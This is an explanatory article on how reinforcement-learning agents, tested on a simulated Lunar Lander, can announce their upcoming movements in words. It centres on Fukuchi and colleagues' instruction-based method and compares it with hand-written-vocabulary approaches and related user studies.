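# How reinforcement-learning agents can tell people in words what they are about to do, without a predefined vocabulary

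## What does it mean for a learning agent to announce its next movement?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In most current systems, the agent's learned rule for choosing actions is a very large set of numbers that people cannot interpret. Someone working beside a robot controlled by such a rule therefore has to predict its next movement mostly from what it has done so far. An announcement is a statement of what the agent is about to do, such as "fall to the left" for a descending rocket.

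Research on such statements belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make learned behaviour understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers. Work on announcing a coming motion in words is a small part of the field, and much of it comes from Yosuke Fukuchi and his colleagues, most of them at Keio University in Japan. They tested their methods on a simulated rocket landing.

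### The rocket and its policy

The simulation is Lunar Lander, a two-dimensional physics game that researchers use as a test task. A rocket starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push and has to land gently on a pad. The game's rules, set out in the Farama Foundation's official documentation, *Lunar Lander*, illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning.

At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state. Here the state consists of eight numbers: two for the rocket's position, two for its velocity, one for its tilt, one for how fast the tilt is changing, and two for whether each leg touches the ground. An action is one command at one time step. The rocket has four possible actions: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine.

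After each step the agent receives a reward, a single number that goes up as the rocket nears the pad, slows down and straightens. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3, and each frame of side-engine fire subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds another 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. The total reward is the sum over one descent, or episode, and a descent that scores at least 200 counts as a solution.

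The policy is the learned rule that links states to actions. Researchers write it π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent acts, the physics of the game produces a new state and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Learning consists of adjusting the policy until the total reward is as high as possible. Most methods maximise a discounted total,

r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> + …

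where γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below one, so that later rewards count for less. Fukuchi's doctoral thesis, which he published in Japanese as 福地 (2023), *AIエージェントの挙動に関する共通認識の構築に向けた人とのコミュニケーションモデルの研究*, sets γ to 0.995. At that setting a reward 100 steps away still carries about 61% of its weight, so the policy has to take account of consequences well beyond the next engine firing.

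In the original game the pad never moves, so anyone who has seen one descent knows where the next rocket is heading. In *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2017) placed the pad at random on the left, in the centre or on the right to make the rocket harder for people to anticipate. The agent receives the pad's location along with the rest of the state.

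Looking inside the agent does not help an observer much. The policy in the thesis is a deep neural network with three hidden layers of 512 units each, which means more than half a million adjustable numbers between those layers alone, and none of them individually represents "left" or "right". A programmer can feed the current state into the network and read off the next action, but one action is hardly a movement. As 福地 points out, the same engine firing has different effects at different speeds and tilts, and firing the left engine does not immediately carry the rocket to the right. The motion people see results from many actions in quick succession. To predict where the rocket will go, somebody has to work out the action, the state that follows, the action in that state, and so on for dozens of steps.

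### Reasons, summaries and announcements

An observer puzzled by what the rocket has just done might ask for an explanation. *State2Explanation* (2023), a method for explaining agents through concepts that people understand, provides such explanations for Lunar Lander. One begins "Fire side engine because it moves lander closer to the center" and goes on to mention lower speed, less tilt and saved fuel. It gives the reason for one action in one state, which is useful to an engineer who suspects that the agent has learned to do the right thing for the wrong reasons. An observer learns much less from it about where the rocket will be sixty steps later, because the same sentence could accompany a firing in a descent that ends on the pad or beside it.

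People may also ask for an account of the agent's behaviour as a whole. The methods Saulières describes for this include policy summaries, which can be a selection of typical or critical moments, and decision trees that imitate the network in a readable form. For the rocket, a summary might be a dozen sample landings. Somebody deciding whether to use the agent would want to see them. But because the landing pad moves between episodes, a summary of all descents does not show where this rocket is going now. It also goes out of date if the agent keeps learning.

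An announcement tells a person what the agent will do next in its current task, such as the next part of a descent, and it has to arrive before the agent makes that movement. It doesn't have to include a reason. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, treating "What do you plan to do" and "Why did you take a certain action" as separate questions with separate procedures for answering them. A person who knows why a robot turned can sometimes guess where it will turn next, but an announcement removes the need to guess.

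An announcement is useful to people who share a space with the agent because it comes before the movement. An explanation given after a robot arm has swung may help improve the next version of the robot, but it doesn't help the person who was standing in the way. Fukuchi and colleagues argue that people who work together need to know how the others will behave, both to avoid dangerous misunderstandings and to decide who does what. The thesis adds that a robot's actions change the world irreversibly, so unpredictable ones can cause accidents. *Explaining Intelligent Agent's Future Motion on Basis of Vocabulary Learning* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on the same problem, describes it as a lack of explainability about "what they are going to do". A wrong announcement can harm a listener who relies on it, so experiments are needed to test whether announcements improve people's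 predictions.

### Forecast and intention

Suppose the pad is in the centre and the rocket approaches it from the right, moving left too fast. The policy fires the engines in a pattern that usually brings the rocket down on the pad, but this time the rocket brakes too late and will drift past the pad and land on the left. "To the centre" would correctly state the agent's intention, if intention means what the agent is aiming at, but the correct forecast would be "to the left".

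Agents fail often enough for the difference between a forecast and an intention to matter. Of the two agents Fukuchi and colleagues prepared for their 2017 study, the better one had an 83.3% chance of landing softly on the goal, and the other, still in the middle of its training, had a 63.3% chance. A bystander to the left of the pad needs a forecast of where the rocket will go. An instructor who wants to correct the agent may care more about its intention, because a rocket that aims at the right place and misses needs different help from one that aims at the wrong place.

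A reinforcement-learning agent may not have intentions. Many such agents are model-free, meaning that they learn without a model of how the world responds to their actions. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, describe a model-free agent as looking up an action for each state without planning, but they think it can still act with intent. They use a definition from legal theory that doesn't require planning: somebody acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want the outcome, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They concede that explaining the intent requires a model, even if having it does not. Whether the word "believe" fits a look-up rule is open to dispute. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are more cautious, warning that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous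 because not every agent has explicit ones. They defend the practice only where it is useful and testable against the agent's behaviour.

Their own test measures intention as a probability. A person first proposes a goal that the agent might have, such as a cleaning robot wanting to dock when its battery is low. The method then uses records of past behaviour to estimate how likely the agent is to achieve that goal from its present state, and attributes the intention if the probability exceeds a threshold the user chooses. In the case of the drifting rocket, the measured intention falls towards zero as the rocket slides past the pad, because a good landing becomes less likely, even though the agent is still aiming at the same pad. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, objects more generally that the measure does not separate how desirable a goal is to the agent from how feasible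 it is. She proposes also computing the highest probability the agent could reach if it chose every action to achieve that goal. If this probability is high but the intention value is low, that would suggest the agent is not really pursuing the goal. Low values for both would suggest that the goal has moved out of reach.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, look for an agent's intention in what it learned to expect. They study agents that learn a value for each action in each state, which is the total reward that should follow from that action. They prove that, in general, the future an agent expects cannot be recovered from these values after training. In their counterexample, a short chain of choices, the agent can go up or down from the starting point, and the best continuation is worth 2 points on either branch. The learned value of the starting point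 is therefore 2 whichever branch the agent favours, so the route cannot be worked out from the value.

The remedy is to keep a second record during training, called a belief map, or **H**. For each state and action, it stores how often the agent expects to visit every later state, giving less weight to visits further in the future. Multiplying these expected visits by their rewards and adding the products gives exactly the learned value. This equality is guaranteed for agents that store their values in a table starting from zero. It is not guaranteed for deep networks, although the method still produced usable pictures with them.

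The belief map can disagree with a forecast. For example, Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past hands. Its belief map gave too much weight to going over 21 after another card, so the agent stopped drawing early. Here the belief map explains the agent's excessive caution by showing what it had learned to expect, whereas simulating the hand forward shows what would happen if it drew a card.

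In the work on announcing motion in words, "intended motion" means the forecast. Fukuchi and colleagues speak of the "target" of the agent's actions, which sounds like an aim, but they define it as a change of state:

Δs<sub>t</sub> = s<sub>t+n</sub> − s<sub>t</sub>

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the present state and s<sub>t+n</sub> is the state that a simulation of the agent's own policy predicts for *n* steps later. The horizon of the announcement, *n*, was 60 in the experiments. By this definition, the drifting rocket should announce "to the left", even though the pad is in the centre. *Self-model acquisition and target explanation of a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2017), a second report from the same year, also has the agent find its target by predicting the results of its actions.

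If an announcement is a forecast of the agent's movement over the next *n* steps, anyone can check it by waiting and looking, and nobody needs to settle whether the agent has beliefs or desires. The proof by Yau and colleagues does not rule out such a forecast, because it comes from running the policy forward rather than from reconstructing expectations from stored values. The forecast does require a good model for computing the next state from the current state and action. For the rocket, Fukuchi and colleagues used the game's own physics engine to remove uncertainty from the prediction, but a robot in a workshop has no such engine.

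### Learning with an instructor

A forecast in the form of Δs is a list of numbers. One possible source of words to describe it is a person who talks to the agent while it learns.

Trial and error takes a very long time when there are many possible states and actions, and the problem is worst for robots in the real world. Interactive reinforcement learning can shorten the search by having an instructor, either a person or a more skilled program, guide the agent in real time during training. Some instructors give extra rewards for good behaviour, and others give instructions in words. 福地 separates this from instruction following, in which the task is to carry out what the person says. In interactive reinforcement learning, the agent has its own task and reward and could in principle learn alone, but the instructions help it learn faster.

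In the Lunar Lander studies, a simple program stands in for the instructor. At every time step, it compares the rocket's horizontal position with the two flags at the edges of the pad. The instruction is "go left" if the rocket is to the right of both flags, "go right" if it is to the left of both, and to fall straight down if it is between them. The program ignores speed, so a rocket moving left fast enough to overshoot the pad still receives "go left" until it crosses the right-hand flag.

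Three possible instructions carry far less information than an eight-number state, so Fukuchi and colleagues expect an agent to connect the instructions with its actions sooner than it can connect the states, and to use the state for finer control. The instructions are also phrases that people use for movements, and Instruction-based Behavior Explanation, a method they proposed in 2017, reuses them to announce the agent's own movements.

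## Why not write the agent's vocabulary in advance?

A developer who wants a robot to describe its movements can write the phrases in advance, along with a rule for when each one applies. The phrases form a predefined vocabulary, and each rule supplies its phrase's grounding, which is the link between the phrase and the motions it describes. Several research groups have built systems this way, and for some tasks this is enough. It works less well for something like the lunar lander, whose visible movements come from dozens of small engine firings.

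### A robot that answers questions

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets a robot describe its own policy and answer questions from the people who work with it. Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on several kinds of controller, including hand-written conditional rules and deep reinforcement learning. It works from a record of what the controller does, so nobody has to interpret the numbers inside the controller.

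Suppose a workshop robot inspects parts and picks up widgets. Its developer first writes predicates, statements that are true or false of the current situation, such as "a human is near" or "a widget is within reach". For each predicate, a small program called a binary classifier takes the robot's sensor readings and outputs true or false. The developer also gives each action a phrase, such as "inspect the part".

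The system then builds a statistical model of the robot's behaviour, which 福地 describes as a Markov decision process. Here, that amounts to a record of the action the robot takes in each state and the state that follows. People ask questions using fixed templates. His examples include "When will you pick up the widget?", "Why didn't you inspect the part?" and "What will you do when a human is near you?"

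To answer the question about the widget, the system finds the states in which the robot picks one up, converts each state into a list of predicates, and searches the lists for combinations that tend to occur with that action. Suppose that in nearly all of those states "a widget is within reach" is true and "a human is near" is false. The system can then join the phrases into a sentence such as "I will pick up the widget when a widget is within reach and no human is near." For the question about a nearby human, it starts with the states in which a human is near and finds the action the robot usually takes there. For the question about the uninspected part, it compares the present situation with those in which the robot does inspect parts.

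These answers are conditional, so a colleague who hears one still has to check whether the conditions hold now. A program could do this too, because it can evaluate every predicate on the current state. The size of the answers is a more serious problem. Ten predicates allow 1,024 combinations of true and false, and twenty allow more than a million. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, expect the overview of predicates and actions to become too large for people to follow in bigger planning and control problems. They also object that the system reports which actions go with which situations without giving a motive for the actions.

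### Templates for longer stretches of behaviour

Their own method still depends on hand-picked concepts, but it describes future outcomes. The developer defines state concepts and outcomes, and marks each outcome as good or bad. In their example, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps and a monster. The state concepts include being next to a forest or a wall, and the outcomes include reaching the goal and falling into a trap.

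The method simulates the agent's policy for *n* steps, translates every simulated state and action into these concepts and outcomes, and puts them into a template that begins "For the next n actions I will mostly perform a". A completed template might describe an agent that will mostly move up for the next six actions, pass a forest and reach the goal. This is a full announcement of what the agent is about to do, written entirely in a predefined vocabulary.

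The method can also answer contrastive questions, which ask why the agent does one thing rather than another. For this it needs a second policy that behaves as the questioner suggested. Van der Waa and colleagues construct it by adding a bonus to the agent's learned values:

Q<sub>f</sub>(s, a) = Q<sub>t</sub>(s, a) + Q<sub>I</sub>(s, a)

Here Q<sub>t</sub> is the learned value of action *a* in state *s*, and Q<sub>I</sub> is a bonus for the actions the questioner proposed. The bonus shrinks as the simulated states get further from the present one, so the second policy gradually returns to the agent's normal behaviour. The program simulates both policies and reports the consequences that only the agent's own policy would have.

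In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and chose which helped them understand the agent better. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The survey measured only preference, and van der Waa and colleagues note that the next action in their small grid was usually obvious. A later user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), found that people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and that complete explanations were never worse than contrastive ones as long as they were reasonably short.

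Hand-written rules can also produce training data for a neural network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, did this for the video game Ms. Pacman, where the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. Their program removes one object at a time from the game image and recalculates the value of the agent's action, which gives each object an importance score. Rules then rank the objects, keep at most a handful of nearby ones, and fill a template that starts with the direction of movement. A neural network trained on these sentences learns to generate similar ones from recent game images, maps of Ms. Pacman's position and the importance scores. Given these inputs from one time step earlier, the network describes a movement that has not happened yet.

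Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the explanations accounted for Ms. Pacman's current movement. The rule-based sentences averaged 5.11, compared with 4.89 for a picture that highlighted the important objects. The neural network's sentences averaged 5.08, compared with 4.93 for the picture. These differences in satisfaction are small, and the people who rated the sentences could also see the pictures.

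A more serious weakness of the rules is that an observer would get no sentence when the agent does something surprising. The rules are based on the assumption that Ms. Pacman approaches food and avoids ghosts. If she heads for a ghost with no apparent reason nearby, the program skips the movement as unexplainable. The neural network can produce a sentence for such a moment, but it learned from sentences about situations that the rules could explain. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a new application needs new rules and a retrained network.

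### Thirteen sentences for the lunar lander

*State2Explanation* applies a predefined vocabulary to the lander itself. The researchers took their concepts from the terms of the game's reward: position, speed, tilt, fuel use, leg contact and landing. These form 13 possible combinations, each with one fixed explanation. A neural network learned to match situations to explanations by training on about 324,000 correct pairs and five times as many incorrect ones. For a new situation, it retrieves the closest explanation, which in Lunar Lander was almost always the right one.

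That accuracy is weaker evidence of usefulness than it seems. Twelve of the 13 explanations give the same three benefits: the action brings the lander closer to the centre, slows it and reduces its tilt. Three of these twelve, which differ only in what they add about fuel, cover 78% of the correct pairs. So for most of a descent, a listener learns little beyond which engine is firing.

To deal with the repetition, the researchers filtered out concepts that were not urgent, using thresholds an expert chose by looking at a well-trained agent's descents. They also grouped repeated patterns over time, which gives sentences such as "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt".

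A study with 105 beginners tested whether the explanations helped people fly the lander themselves. Each participant played three scored games, watched an expert agent land once, and then played three more. The seven groups of 15 differed in what they read while watching. The score was the average reward per action, adjusted for how well the participant had played beforehand.

| What participants read | Mean adjusted score | Standard deviation |
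|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.051 | 0.191 |
| The action only | −0.049 | 0.136 |
| The action and its learned value | −0.067 | 0.211 |
| Concept explanation for each action | −0.043 | 0.192 |
| Concept explanation, filtered | 0.034 | 0.190 |
| Concept explanation, grouped over time | 0.100 | 0.154 |
| Concept explanation, filtered and grouped | 0.156 | 0.182 |

Explaining every action separately made almost no difference. Combining filtering and grouping worked significantly better than each of the four conditions at the top of the table. But participants in every group tended to believe they had improved, so their impressions were a poor guide to whether the explanations had worked.

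The study measured people's own flying and did not ask them to predict the agent's movements. The explanations also had an advantage in this test. Their concepts came from the reward function that the researchers used to score participants, so people who read them were, in effect, learning how the game awards points.

### What the left engine does

The lander has only four commands, but a developer could not describe its movements by writing one phrase for each, because firing the left engine, for example, does not always produce the same movement.

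If the rocket is upright and almost still, a burst from the engine can start a sideways drift. If it is already drifting fast the other way, the same burst only slows it, and an observer sees it keep going that way. If the rocket is leaning, the burst may straighten it. *State2Explanation* describes a trained agent that starts firing the left engine when the rocket has strayed too far sideways during its descent, but also fires the left and right engines in quick alternation to control the tilt.

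A developer could write separate phrases for different conditions. With just three levels each for sideways speed, tilt and rotation, every command would need 27 rules, or 108 for all four commands.

Timing complicates these rules. A burst changes the rocket's speed and rotation immediately, but its position changes only over the following steps. The new tilt also changes the direction in which the main engine pushes when it next fires. By the time a drift is clearly visible, the agent may have sent many other commands. A rule that pairs each command with the movement visible at that moment would therefore attribute the effects of earlier firings to the left engine. 福地 gives three reasons why hand-written vocabularies are difficult for motor control: this delay, the rate at which a controller sends commands, and the number of dimensions each command can have. On the last point, the lander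 is easier than a robot arm, which may need a separate number for every joint.

Even a perfect description of one burst would tell a listener too little to be useful. An announcement that covers 60 steps would need 60 such descriptions, and the listener would have to work out their combined effect. Nobody could write a phrase for every possible sequence, because four commands over 60 steps allow more than 10<sup>36</sup> sequences. Fukuchi and colleagues make this objection to Hayes and Shah's system, which attaches phrases to actions in single time steps.

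All of these difficulties come from naming commands, and a developer can avoid them by naming the movement instead. The program would simulate the next 60 steps and announce "fall to the left" if the rocket ended up more than a chosen distance to the left. The simulation would already account for speed, tilt and delay. Two similar rules would cover falling straight down and falling to the right. Van der Waa and colleagues' method also simulates several steps before choosing its words, so a fixed vocabulary can describe more than single actions.

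Writing phrases is harder when the agent is still learning. A half-trained lander might hover above the pad for 60 steps. The three rules would produce "fall straight down" because the rocket has not moved sideways, which would mislead a person standing below. The developer could add a phrase for hovering after seeing it happen, but by then the agent may have begun to spin or slide along the ground.

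Fukuchi and colleagues also point out that Hayes and Shah's system relies on the policy staying the same after it builds its statistical model. Rebuilding the model from new recordings of behaviour would update the statistics, but it would not supply a phrase for a motion that nobody had anticipated. Simulating the current policy would likewise keep the forecast up to date without adding phrases to the list.

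### When a fixed vocabulary is enough

A lift needs only a few phrases, such as "going up" and "doors closing", so having it learn them would be pointless. Fukuchi accepts that writing a vocabulary by hand is also fairly easy for agents that move around a grid. Hand-designed communication can help people who work with real robots too. Fukuchi and colleagues describe an earlier robot that projected information onto nearby objects. Although programmers had designed everything it displayed, it made collaborative tasks more effective and efficient.

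*State2Explanation* includes a second study, on Connect 4, a board game in which players drop tokens into columns. Each action in this game is a complete move with an obvious meaning, such as blocking the opponent, and explanations of single actions did help. The 15 participants who read them had a mean adjusted score of 0.215, compared with −0.039 for those who read nothing. The two games differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the size of an action caused the difference, but it fits the view that a phrase for each action is useful when each action is an event people would naturally name.

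Known meanings also make errors easier to find. The Connect 4 concepts have exact definitions, so the researchers could check the network's explanations automatically. Its first choice was correct about 88% of the time, and they could see which concepts it confused. A developer can read all 13 lander explanations before anyone relies on them. If the program announces "fall to the left" when its rule requires something else, the developer has a definite mistake to correct. If an agent has worked out its own meaning for "left", people have to discover that meaning before they can judge whether the agent used the word correctly.

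### Three senses of "without a predefined vocabulary"

"Without a predefined vocabulary" can mean that nobody lists the agent's phrases beforehand. The agent might pick them up from whatever an instructor happens to say, or a pretrained language model might generate them. This would help with the hovering lander if the instructor or the model used a word for hovering. The agent would still need a way to match that word to the movements it describes.

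It can also mean that nobody writes the grounding. The developer might allow only three phrases, "fall to the left", "fall straight down" and "fall to the right", but let the agent learn from data which movements each phrase describes. The developer then doesn't have to write rules for every combination of speed and tilt, but the agent still has no phrase for hovering.

The remaining sense concerns how finely the phrases divide motion. A developer who writes "fall to the left" also has to decide how far left the rocket must go, whether a slight drift needs its own phrase, and how many steps the announcement should cover. An agent could learn what its phrases mean while a developer still made all these choices. For example, Instruction-based Behavior Explanation, the method of Fukuchi and colleagues, learns what the instructor's expressions mean, but in their experiments the instructions took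 only three values, and the researchers chose both the 60-step horizon and the number of movement groups.

Without hand-written rules linking phrases to motions, a method for the lander has to learn from examples which phrase people would use for a forecast of its next stretch of motion, and it has to keep working as the policy changes. If there is no fixed list of phrases either, the method also needs a source of new words and a way to connect them to new motions. If nobody sets the level of detail or the time horizon in advance, it must adjust both to what the listener needs to know. A useful benchmark for any such method is the hand-written rule that simulates 60 steps and picks one of three phrases, because that rule takes a few lines of code and everyone can see what its words mean.

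## How can an agent learn to describe its motion from the instructions it was given?

Like the hand-written rule, Instruction-based Behavior Explanation (IBE) first simulates the next 60 steps. It then uses a record of the instructions the rocket received during training instead of a threshold set by a developer. If "fall to the left" often came just before a certain kind of movement in descents that went well, the phrase probably describes that movement.

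### Simulating the next 60 steps

Fukuchi and colleagues write the simulation as a loop. The program starts from the current state and picks the action the policy gives the highest probability. A model called the predictor then predicts the next state, and the program repeats the process from that state, *n* times in all. The state change, Δs, is the final state minus the starting state.

Suppose the horizontal position is 0 at the centre of the screen and 1 at the right edge. A rocket that moves from 0.5 to 0.1 in 60 simulated steps has a horizontal change of −0.4. The other parts of Δs are the changes in its height, speed and tilt. Because the program subtracts the starting position, moving from 0.5 to 0.1 counts the same as moving from 0.2 to −0.2, which suits a phrase like "to the left".

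The subtraction also discards the route. A rocket that swings left and comes back within 60 steps has a horizontal change of zero, so the agent would announce a straight fall, even though someone standing on the left might need a warning. Δs doesn't include any measure of uncertainty either. If the policy gives the left engine a probability of 51% and the right engine 49%, the program simulates only the left engine, and the forecast doesn't show how close the choice was.

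### Turning instructions into a scale

The program that stands in for the instructor issues its three instructions as numbers: −1 for "fall to the left", 0 for "fall straight down" and +1 for "fall to the right". IBE stores these numbers along with the states and rewards. To work out what each number means, it keeps only the descents with the highest total reward and calculates the state change that followed each instruction.

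It then sorts these state changes into groups with k-means clustering, a standard method that places *k* centres among the data and assigns each point to the nearest one. Fukuchi and colleagues used eight clusters. They normalised the data beforehand, which keeps quantities with large numerical values from dominating the grouping. For each cluster C<sup>i</sup>, the program averages the instructions that accompanied its movements:

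e<sup>i</sup> = E[m\* | m\* ∈ M\*<sup>i</sup>]

Here m\* is an instruction and M\*<sup>i</sup> is the set of instructions that came with the movements in cluster *i*. Finally, the program rescales the averages to lie between −1 and 1. The agent announces the rescaled value, m<sup>i</sup>, whenever its forecast falls into cluster *i*.

An invented example with five clusters and four instructions in each shows how this works.

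| Movements in the cluster | Accompanying instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, −1, −1, 0 | −0.75 |
| A little to the left | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 |
| Straight down | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A little to the right | 0, 0, 0, +1 | 0.25 |
| Far to the right | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 |

The value 0.25 means "slightly right", which the instructor never said. It arises because small movements to the right are paired with a mixture of instructions. A rocket just outside the left-hand flag is told "fall to the right" and needs to move only a little. A rocket just inside the flag can make the same small movement after being told "fall straight down". Large movements to the right, at least in good descents, nearly always begin well outside the pad, so almost all of them are paired with +1.

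福地 later displayed announcements as bar charts because earlier research had found that showing how well a phrase fits helps people predict the movement. But a degree reaches its maximum of 1 when every instruction in a cluster is the same, so crossing a quarter of the screen and crossing half of it would both get a 1 if the instructor had said "right" every time. A listener could also mistake 0.25 for a 25% chance of going right, when it describes the mixture of past instructions.

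Rescaling can make the announced number depend partly on which other movements happened to be in the data. The 2017 paper does not give a formula for rescaling, but a common choice is to stretch the averages so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. In the example, this would turn −0.75 into −1 and move the straight fall from 0 to about −0.14, which a listener might take as a slight drift to the left.

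The clusters can also be uneven. In the experiment, most of the eight values lay towards the right, so IBE could describe rightward movements in more detail than leftward ones. In one descent the rocket drifted gently left while the announced values stayed around zero, which misled viewers into expecting a straight fall. Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that how to divide up the state changes needs more thought.

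The trouble probably comes partly from k-means grouping movements by every part of the state at once. Some of the eight clusters may separate fast descents from slow ones, or tilted rockets from upright ones, leaving too few to separate a gentle leftward drift from a straight fall. A developer could cluster on horizontal movement alone, but would then have to decide by hand what the instructor's phrases are about.

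### Why only the best descents count

Early in training, a rocket that receives "fall to the left" may well veer right and crash. If IBE learned from that descent, it would connect the instruction with the wrong movement. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore assume that an agent that receives more reward is more likely to have followed its instruction, and they discard descents with low reward.

Here, the agent has "followed" an instruction if its movement matched the instruction. The agent already receives the pad's location, so it could ignore the instructions and still fly towards the pad. The pad's location determines both the instruction and much of the reward, so movements that earn a high reward will tend to match the instructions anyway. This works as long as the instructor wants the outcome the agent is rewarded for. In their report on self-models, Fukuchi and colleagues accordingly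 describe the agent as estimating the meanings of expressions from a "shared reward".

They tested the assumption on the two agents that landed softly in 63.3% and 83.3% of descents. For each agent, they compared the rocket's sideways movement in the 60 steps after an instruction between the top 25% of descents by total reward and the rest. The movements matched the instructions more often in the top group, and the difference was clearer for the weaker agent. The evidence consists of histograms for "fall to the left" and "fall straight down", with no statistical test and no histogram for "fall to the right".

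It makes sense that the filter helped more with the weaker agent, because discarding the lower three-quarters of descents removes more failures from its data. If the top quarter were all soft landings, about 49% of the weaker agent's discarded descents would be failures, compared with about 22% of the better agent's. The filter would help a beginner less. If only 5% of a beginner's descents ended in a soft landing, at least four-fifths of the top quarter would be failures.

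Even a successful descent can contain misleading examples, because the total reward covers the whole descent while each instruction applies to one moment. For example, a rocket to the right of the pad may still be moving quickly to the right when the agent is told to "fall to the left". A skilled agent begins to brake, but the rocket keeps drifting right for a while before it turns back and lands perfectly. IBE would pair some of that rightward drift with "fall to the left". Averaging over many descents will hide such cases only if they are rare among similar movements.

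The assumption would be even weaker in a task whose reward had little to do with the instructions. If most of the lander's points came from saving fuel, the highest-scoring descents would be those that used the least, and selecting them would reveal little about what "left" means. The assumption can also fail when the agent is aiming for a different landing pad from the one the instructor wants.

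### What the agent learned and what the researchers supplied

In this experiment, the agent learned the grounding, but the researchers supplied the three phrases, and nobody gave the agent spoken or written instructions.

They also ordered the phrases by coding them as −1, 0 and +1, which places falling straight down halfway between falling left and falling right. The averages depend on this order. If half the instructions in a cluster were −1 and half were +1, the average would be 0, and the agent would announce a straight fall even though the instructor had never asked for one with that movement. Words such as "hover", "spin" and "land" have no natural order, so averaging numbers assigned to them would be meaningless. A program could instead report the share of instructions that used each word.

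For the lander, IBE does not save much design work compared with the hand-written rule. Someone still has to choose the horizon, the number of clusters, the share of descents to keep and the numerical code, while the rule needs only a horizon and a threshold for sideways movement. IBE has the advantage when the threshold is hard to guess or differs between instructors, because its scale would adjust to someone who says "left" only for large movements. The 2017 experiment compared IBE with giving no announcement, so it cannot show whether the learned scale helps people more than the rule would.

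### Gestures with unknown meanings

In a study by Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, a person did give the instructions, using gestures to show a robot what to do as it learned to sort objects on a table. The robot's software could recognise each gesture but had no information about which action it referred to. Najar and colleagues call these gestures unlabeled instructions. The study was meant to speed up learning, not to make the robot announce its actions, but the robot faced the same problem of working out what its instructor meant.

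Their method gives every action in every state a preference, p(s, a), which determines how likely the robot is to choose that action. After each action, the program calculates whether things went better or worse than expected:

δ<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γV(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − V(s<sub>t</sub>)

V is the total reward that the program expects from a state. The preference for the action goes up if δ is positive and down if δ is negative. The program also keeps a preference p(i, a) for each action a under each gesture i, and changes it by the same amount as the preference in the state where the teacher made the gesture. If a gesture appears in 20 states, the program therefore gets evidence about its meaning from all 20. Once the meaning is clear, the robot can use the gesture in states where it has little experience.

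In simulations with a program as the teacher, adding unlabeled instructions made learning much faster. When the robot learned only from the teacher's approval or disapproval of each action, 99% of training sessions reached the required standard within 503 steps on the sorting task and 393 steps in a maze. With the instructions, they reached it within 103 and 39 steps.

Najar and colleagues then ran 16 sessions on a real robot, with the first author as the teacher. He used nine gestures, one for each action, and nodded or shook his head to give feedback. The gestures cut the average training time from 33 minutes to 25 with a simple description of the objects, and from 67 minutes to 31 with a more detailed one. The only teacher knew exactly how the system worked, so we can't tell from these results how well it would handle the gestures of somebody new to it.

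As with IBE, the researchers fixed the set of instructions and the program learned to link each one to its meaning. Each gesture refers to an action, such as picking up an object with the left hand, while IBE links its instructions to state changes. The sorting robot could use this link in reverse to display the gesture for its next action, but it could not announce anything beyond that.

In the maze experiments, learning could also go wrong when the teacher and the robot wanted the same thing. Many places in the maze had two equally good next moves, and the simulated teacher always indicated the one it preferred. If the robot had learned the other move, the reward confirmed the wrong meaning for the gesture. When the robot learned from the reward alone and received instructions in half of the states, 99% of sessions finished within about 67,000 steps, compared with 25,000 without any instructions.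 In a simplified maze with only one best move in each place, instructions in half of the states reduced this limit from about 24,000 steps to 19,000. Approval and disapproval from the teacher also solved the problem, because the robot could find out that it had misread a gesture.

IBE has no such feedback and relies on reward in a similar way. The lander avoids most of this ambiguity because, with a single landing pad, there is usually one sensible direction. But a robot going round a table could pass it on either side. If the instructor says "go left" and the robot earns a high reward by going right, IBE would count the episode as evidence that "go left" describes a movement to the right.

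Random mistakes by the instructor are less of a problem. Najar and colleagues found that their method still sped up learning when up to about 30% of instructions were wrong. IBE's averages should also tolerate some errors. If every instruction in a leftward cluster should be −1, but 30% are wrong and split evenly between 0 and +1, the average becomes −0.55. If the same happens on the right, the average there becomes +0.55, and rescaling restores the two averages to −1 and +1. Rescaling would not help if the instructor regularly confused left and right. The instructions in the lander experiments came from a rule and contained no random mistakes, whereas 福地 notes that people's feedback to learning agents tends to be irregular and inconsistent.

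### When the agent keeps learning

IBE links each phrase to a change of state, regardless of the commands that produced it. A half-trained agent may move the rocket left with long, clumsy engine bursts, and a skilled one with a few short bursts, but "fall to the left" describes both movements. Only the forecast depends on the policy, and simulation keeps the forecast up to date. In principle, then, the agent can continue training without anyone reteaching it the phrases.

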